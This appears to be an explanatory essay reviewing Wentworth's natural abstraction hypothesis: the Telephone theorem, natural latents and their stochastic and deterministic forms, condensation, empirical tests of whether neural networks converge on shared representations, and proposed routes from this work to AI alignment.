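The Telephone theorem describes only the information that survives an infinitely long chain. The rotation of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before it could reach another galaxy or last until the heat death of the universe. Taken literally, the theorem therefore excludes the theory's own standard example of a natural abstraction. The reviewers wanted to know what happens at intermediate distances and times, and in particular whether there are distinct levels of abstraction or a continuous range.

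Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, published a separate review soon after theirs, having questioned Wentworth at length. Soares had independently come to share the hope behind the theory, and he explained it with a box of gas. Someone with near-perfect knowledge of the gas's starting state and enough computing power could predict the velocity of particle 57 after a long time by simulating every collision. Anyone with much less than that, whether human or superintelligent, can do no better than a standard probability distribution based on the average energy. A slightly smarter mind would not discover some further quantity, a "double-energy", that improved the prediction. The hope is that concepts like "tree" and "window" are a little like energy in this respect.

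Soares thought that Wentworth had good intuitions but had overstated what his mathematics showed. He objected that the Telephone theorem applies only in the infinite case and that its conclusion is not the limit of any sensible statement about finite cases, so it has no consequences for a concept like "window", which people learn from a finite number of windows. He was also unsure whether the idea behind redundancy was circular. If "window" means whatever we can still deduce from the other windows after forgetting everything about one of them, we must already know which objects are windows.

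Another commenter, who regularly asked Wentworth about his progress, had never felt misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics to him as tentative. Wentworth answered that he had talked with Soares when his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak, before he realised how hard the finite case would be. He doubted that this explained the whole disagreement.

### Natural latents

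In their September 2025 paper, which does not use infinite chains, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob. The agents assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X_1 and X_2, but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

A natural latent meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. A latent Λ mediates between X_1 and X_2 if they are independent once we know Λ. For example, the unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls. A latent Λ′ is redundant if we can work it out from either X_1 or X_2 alone, just as we can work out the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of a photograph of it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is roughly a natural latent for two well-separated regions, because we can work it out from either region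 and, once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the other.

The central theorem, "mediator determines redund", is that if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. X_1 and X_2 both contain Λ′, so they have it in common. But once we know Λ, they have nothing left in common that we don't already know. Λ must therefore have told us Λ′. In the approximate version, each failure of the conditions adds to the possible error:

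H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X_1; X_2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X_1) + H(Λ′ | X_2).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ. The first term on the right is the mediation error, and the other two are the redundancy errors. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and each redundancy condition by at most ε_red, the right side is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is Λ and the median of the first batch is Λ′. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, nearly all of it from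 coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03. There is about a 6% chance that the bias is that close to one half, and in those cases the median is almost equally likely to be either side.

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Since only one of the two redundancy conditions has any error, counting them separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, by a normal approximation. The Telephone theorem could not provide this kind of finite result.

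The theorem implies that a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, and that any two natural latents for the same parts are functions of each other. Wentworth and Lorell use this to answer the question about Alice and Bob. When both of their latents mediate between X_1 and X_2, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part is the central theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use either X_1 or X_2 as his latent, because each trivially makes the two parts independent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

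### How much of the gap does this close?

The new theorems largely resolve the objection about infinite limits. Wentworth and Lorell also describe chains in which, after some number of steps, one part of the state is almost certainly preserved and the rest is effectively random. They expect the preserved part to be an approximate natural latent between the start and that later step. A gear's rotation can therefore be such a latent between now and a second from now, even if no trace of it reaches another galaxy. Whether real systems separate this cleanly is an empirical question.

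The choice of variables is now an explicit assumption. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide what they observe into X_1 and X_2. The assumption is modest, because Alice and Bob need only one such division and can disagree about everything else they observe. But the theorems do not show how they would reach that agreement.

They must also make the same predictions about those two parts. One reader concluded from this that if a superintelligence were not much better than people at predicting some part of the world, an approximate mapping would have to exist between its concepts and ours for that part. Wentworth replied that the theorems are not always reliable when the predictions agree only approximately, although he has another version that is reliable in that case, based on an idealised method of prediction that considers all computer programs. The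 requirement that predictions agree is important because people will often want an AI precisely because it predicts better than they do.

The encoding problem remains. Suppose Alice's natural latent is a string of 1,000 bits and Bob stores the same string scrambled by a one-way permutation. His latent also meets both conditions, so the theorem correctly implies that hers is a function of his. But computing that function means unscrambling the string, which nobody can do. If the latent had only a million possible values, Alice could scramble them all and make a translation table. The problem is therefore serious only for large latents, but the theory doesn't guarantee that natural latents are small.

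*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof of the central theorem and notes that almost the same steps work with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Using Kolmogorov complexity avoids assigning probabilities to the latents, but it does not solve the encoding problem, because a program that unscrambles a string by trying every possibility is very short even though it would take far too long to run.

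Kosoy's objection also still applies, because the theorems begin with agents that have already learned their models. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions, rather than theorems, about why learning might favour natural latents. A system that can pass only a little information from its observations to its predictions should tend to keep the smallest mediator, while one with unreliable inputs should tend to track whatever it can recover from several of them.

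### Natural latents do not always exist

Like a minimal latent, an exact natural latent exists only if perfectly redundant information explains everything the parts have in common. The normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 have none, because only constants can be calculated with certainty from each variable separately. Even the bias of Carol's coin does not strictly qualify, because no batch of flips determines it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from a batch, but the rounded bias no longer explains all of the correlation between batches.

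Wentworth and Lorell had previously used a looser definition, the stochastic natural latent. It requires only that, once we know X_1, we learn almost nothing more about the latent from X_2, and vice versa. X_1 need not determine the latent. A reader illustrated the difference with a bathroom in which temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone has goosebumps. If both change at about the same temperature, we can learn nearly everything about the temperature from the mirror that we could learn from the skin. But we can't learn the exact temperature from the mirror, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. The deterministic version would be something like "warm enough to fog the mirror or not".

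Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give the clean translation guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one does too, and they offered a $500 prize for a proof. In August 2025 they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with the deterministic latent's errors at most nine times the stochastic one's. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen were trying to improve this bound when they found a fatal flaw in the proof, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). In some cases, one step could increase the error without limit. The flaw did not affect the translation theorem, which concerns deterministic latents directly. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged in a correction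 that it removed their reason for thinking they had lost no generality by dropping stochastic latents.

Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell published a computer-checked proof with a constant of 1,771. Others have since reduced the constant to 96 and shown that it cannot be below 1.948.

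A constant of 96 is still too large for most practical purposes. For two variables with two values each, like the mirror and the goosebumps, one can always get a deterministic latent with a total error of at most half a bit by copying one of the variables or using a constant. The theorem therefore improves on this trivial latent only if the stochastic latent's errors total less than about 0.005 bits. With a constant of 2, that threshold would be 0.25 bits.

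### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that explains everything the parts of a system have in common. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows many latents, each attached to a particular set of observations. For example, 36 points on a page might form four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two groups of two. The centre of a cluster affects only the points in that cluster, the centre of a group affects the points in both of its clusters, and the shape affects all 36 points.

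Condensation scores a model on every possible set of observations. For each set, it adds up the entropy of the latents that affect any observation in the set, and compares the total with the entropy of the observations. The total can never be lower, and in a good model the two are close. A model that generates all 36 points from one large latent scores badly on a single point, because even that point depends on the whole latent. A model with separate latents for the clusters, the groups and the shape scores much better. A perfect score requires that every latent can be worked out from any one observation it affects.

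If two agents both have perfect condensations of the same observations, each latent in one model is a function of the corresponding latent in the other model and that model's latents that affect the same observations plus others. An approximate version allows some information to leak into neighbouring concepts. The theorem that natural latents are functions of each other is a special case, with one latent attached to all the observations. Condensation extends the 2025 results to whole networks of concepts. However, *Condensation and Relevance* points out that condensation, like natural latents, assumes that the agents already agree on some "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments. Its scores are also entropies, so they ignore the amount of computation required.

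Condensation does not yet explain why concepts should be discrete either. It merges any latents that affect exactly the same observations, so it would still put a gear's angular velocity and temperature in a single block.

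## Has the hypothesis been tested, and would it help to align AI?

Wentworth developed much of his mathematics as preparation for experiments. He wanted a tool that could compute the abstractions in any system, such as a simulated gear or a neural network. Researchers could then check whether different networks learn the same abstractions and whether people use them too. A direct calculation would take far too long, so he looked for theorems that would make it manageable. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner call it worrying that no major experiment had appeared almost two years after he announced the project. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running some soon.

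He had made a few smaller attempts. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, but this "basically did not work". Another attempt, on a network that generates images, "worked quite well", though it looked only for abstractions that were local in a certain sense. He did not write up either attempt.

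Wentworth replied that he runs experiments to find the right answers himself, not to build an impressive case for others. He said he already had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not necessarily in a form that others could check. He was still working out details for which it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. This is a fair reason to choose small, informative experiments, but it doesn't explain why he left them unpublished. Without a write-up of the Game of Life attempt, nobody else can tell whether the theory failed or only the algorithm did.

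### A test on handwritten digits

The reviewers suggested an experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The aim is to compute a minimal latent for the pixels and see whether it matches anything a person would recognise.

The experimenter first trains a generative model, which learns how probable each possible image is, and then leaves that model fixed. Next comes a second function, Λ, which takes an image X and returns a summary of it. Λ starts by copying the whole image, which trivially makes the pixels independent of one another. Training then shrinks the summary while trying to preserve that independence, by minimising

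H(Λ(X)) + β · Σ I(X_i; all other pixels | Λ(X)).

The first term is the entropy of the summary. The second measures how much information the rest of the image adds about each pixel once the summary is known, summed over all 784 pixels and weighted by β.

The reviewers' optimistic guess is that Λ would record which digit the image shows and the style of the handwriting. Someone who sees the top half of a six can guess a lot about the bottom half. But if they already knew the digit and the style, seeing the top half would barely improve their guess. As a check, the experimenter could repeat the procedure on sixes alone, where Λ should record only style. A companion experiment would resample the pixels to see whether the digit and style survive. If both experiments worked, they would support the claims that abstractions are discrete (1b), that networks share ours (1d) and that redundancy describes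 abstractions (2a and 2b).

The reviewers admit to several flaws in the experiment. The 784 information terms may take too much computing power to calculate. The generative model may give high probability to images that look nothing like digits. Even if Λ contained only the digit and style, it might store them in a scrambled form that the experimenter could not easily distinguish from failure. The data also leave out the writer's intention, which is the physical cause of the image, so the experiment cannot test the Telephone theorem.

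Neighbouring pixels are also a problem, because the edge of a pen stroke passes through many of them, and the summary Λ has to record exactly where the edge runs to make them independent. The identity of the digit takes only about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), so Λ could consist mostly of stroke edges. The reviewers recommend their idea only as a starting point. Wentworth liked it, and said he had run similarly simple checks on digit-reading networks the previous summer, looking for information at a distance. Nobody appears to have published a test of the full proposal.

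### Do separately trained networks converge?

Machine-learning researchers had been comparing networks for years without Wentworth's definitions, and in 2023 the review called their results mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Language models of different sizes all seem to develop components that continue repeated patterns. But Yixuan Li, Yosinski and colleagues had found features that appeared in one network and not in others. McCoy, Min and Linzen had found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had found that networks trained on a small algebra task learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same sequence. Findings from animal brains are also mixed. Flies, pigeons,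 turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, but only some species arrange these neurons in pinwheel patterns.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. They tested this partly by giving 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language network. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten other pairs that produced the most similar internal states in each network, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. They found that this overlap grows as language models improve. Unrelated networks would share about 1% (10 out of 1,023). Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured 13.5% for one pair of networks.

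Part of the reported convergence was a statistical artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks get higher scores on many similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. Their internal states have more dimensions, which leaves more room for accidental resemblance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

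Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), scores from 0 to 1 how closely two networks agree on the similarity of every pair of items. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

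You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they connected all 1,024 items with the shortest possible set of 1,023 links, then counted the links that each pair of networks shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and agreement generally grew with model size. Agreement shrank when they also required the shared links to match in length. With a tolerance at which a 10% mismatch cut a link's weight to about 0.39, only 35% of the global agreement and 39% of the local agreement remained. The growth with model size also flattened as they tightened the tolerance.

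This suggests that networks agree on relationships much more than on distances. But the new global measure is partly local, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. Some of the close correlation (0.97) that You and colleagues found between their local and global measures therefore follows from how the measures are defined.

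Koepke and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which affects all the tests on 1,024 items. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. When they searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 items among 15 million, the overlap between vision and language networks fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With so many candidates, the vision network's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language network's is a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision networks, or of language networks, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. If one instead compares the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language is stable as the collection grows. So vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently.

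Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, which did not close the gap. The reported trend may also be weakening. On tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, recent language models no longer followed the older models' pattern of becoming more similar to vision networks.

These results count against the Platonic hypothesis more than against Wentworth's. Pose and car model could both be natural abstractions that both networks track, with one network giving more weight to pose and the other to car model. High scores also would not establish his claim that abstractions are discrete. Suppose one network stores the logarithms of a gear's angular velocity and temperature, log ω and log T, while another stores their sum and difference, log(ω·T) and log(ω/T). Distances between gears in the second network are all √2 times those in the first, so the networks would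 get perfect scores on all the measures above, even though the second stores mixtures of the two properties.

Models can also represent an input similarly but differ in what they do with it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems to 16 language models. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether its answer would be right. Among the 14 smaller models, the average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. If models converged by representing the world accurately, one would expect them to be more alike on the problems they got right. However, the CKA scores were uncorrected and came from groups of only about 200 problems, where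 chance similarity is large. In Usama and Chang's own control, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so a high score is poor evidence of learned concepts.

### Shared world or shared data?

Even genuine convergence might come from the training data. Vision networks learn from photographs that people took of things that interested them, using cameras designed for human vision. Language models learn from text that people wrote, mostly about the same things. Two networks could therefore both form a concept of a car because people photograph and describe cars in consistent ways. On this view, a network that learned only from simulations of quantum physics might form concepts with no human counterpart.

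Controlled experiments support part of this explanation. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks while varying how much of their data was identical. Pairs that shared more data generally had more similar representations. They also varied the task while keeping the images fixed. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit, so one network could learn to name shapes and the other digits, or both could learn to name every combination of shape, digit and colour. Networks with more similar tasks became more alike, and overlap in both data and task had the strongest effect. Wentworth could accept this, since he expects narrow systems to learn different subsets of the natural abstractions. But these results mean that similarity between two large models is weak evidence about the world until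 one has accounted for what they were both trained on.

Scientific models offer a better test, because much of their data describes atoms rather than everyday human life. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take text codes as input and others take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, yet their representations align significantly. This alignment is harder to attribute to photography and language, but humans may still have influenced it, because scientists chose which substances to study and how to describe them.

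The cause of convergence matters for alignment mainly if training changes. An AI that learns from human data may share our concepts whichever explanation is right. But if human data is the cause, systems that learn mostly from other sources might not share them.

### Routes to alignment

The reviewers identify four ways Wentworth's work might help align AI. Most directly, whether the Universality Hypothesis is true affects which research is worth doing. If human values were a natural abstraction that most AIs learned, alignment would mainly mean pointing an AI at a concept it already had. Even if AIs and humans shared only simpler concepts, people could communicate with AIs and inspect them more easily. One commenter used Yudkowsky's example of asking an AI for a copy of a strawberry that is identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level. If the hypothesis holds in a strong form,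 a capable AI should understand that request without special translation. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may need to put more effort into making AIs use human concepts.

The reviewers agreed that this question is crucial but doubted that Wentworth's theory was a good way to answer it. They thought researchers who study the insides of networks were already making progress. The later evidence supports their view so far, since none of the network comparisons above relies on Wentworth's definitions.

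The theory might also help define what it means for an agent to have values. A common approach describes values with a function that scores possible outcomes. But people value things like apples and music, and nobody has a precise account of how these relate to the underlying physics. The reviewers found this argument plausible but were unsure that a theory of abstraction had to come first. They gave the example of probability theory, which formally rests on measure theory, though people can do a lot of useful probability without it. Wentworth replied that people see the need only after repeatedly trying and failing to solve these problems. He may be right, but an outsider can't judge the claim on that basis.

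A more ambitious hope is that a theory of abstraction would provide a test for good definitions. Alignment researchers disagree about what "agency", "search" and "modularity" mean, and such a test could settle these disputes much as proofs do in mathematics. The reviewers thought this would be very valuable if it worked, but considered that unlikely. One obstacle is that these concepts seem more mathematical than physical, while the theory mainly covers physical ones. They acknowledged that mathematical concepts can have physical instances, as the Fibonacci sequence does in nature, but recommended that anyone pursuing this route work on mathematical abstraction directly. Wentworth thought success was more likely than they did, but did not expect his reasons to be clear to others yet.

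### Does knowing the circuits tell you what they mean?

The fourth route is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and the two sides disagreed about it most directly. Wentworth thinks its main task is to match structures inside a network with structures in the world, for example by showing that a certain neuron detects trees and nothing else. He argues that researchers therefore need a mathematical account of the structures in the world, and that an ordinary-language label such as "tree neuron" is nearly useless without one.

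The reviewers replied that interpretability researchers were already working on what internal states mean, and they thought that reverse-engineering a network's circuits helps with this. We usually understand a network's inputs, so if we can trace how the network transforms them, we can test guesses about what a later state represents. For example, if a neuron seems to detect curves, we can check whether its connections combine simpler line detectors in a way that would detect a curve.

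Wentworth objected that every neural network is already a circuit with inputs we understand, so if that were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. The method had worked for small, simple cases, such as edge detectors in image networks and the wave-like components of a network that does modular addition. But he said it failed in later layers, where circuits are much larger.

Jenner fully agreed with Wentworth that the method breaks down as circuits grow, though he thought they might differ on how to scale it up. Wentworth's argument shows that a wiring diagram is insufficient, but the reviewers had claimed only that it helps to test guesses, so the remaining disagreement is narrower than it first seems. Jenner was also unsure how Wentworth planned to use a theory of abstraction. His best guess was that researchers would first use it to find parts of a network that are natural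 abstractions, then look at a few inputs that activate each part. If the hypothesis is true, a few examples should be enough to identify the concept, just as they are for a child learning a word. Starting from an arbitrary neuron wouldn't work, because some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A network's internal state may correctly match something in the world without explaining the network's behaviour. Usama and Chang trained simple classifiers to predict from one model's internal states whether its answer would be correct, then applied them to other models. The classifiers were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 63% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the classifiers relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test. The signal was weak to begin with, but the result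 illustrates why researchers need to check whether a network uses a concept as well as whether it contains one.

### Is it the right problem?

Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has argued that Wentworth's agenda does not address the most important bottlenecks in alignment. The reviewers mention his objection only briefly and regard it as largely separate from their own. His objection would matter even if every experiment favoured the hypothesis, because an AI could have exactly the human concept of kindness and still not act kindly. Its developers would have to solve that problem some other way. The reviewers are more positive about the choice of problem. They consider abstraction an important direction for alignment and find it promising that it might help in several distinct ways.

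One of the three later assessed the review in a comment. This was almost certainly Jenner, since the commenter mentions having discussed the review with Wentworth in the comments. He stood by the criticisms but was less sure that the review had been useful or had much impact. He had wanted to correct the overly optimistic view that some newcomers to AI safety had of the work, and people now seemed to discuss natural abstractions much less. He also regretted not making the main disagreement clearer. He and Wentworth had hardly seemed to disagree in the comments, yet he still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than his own views. If he wrote the review again, he would focus on a few key points and worry less about covering everything.
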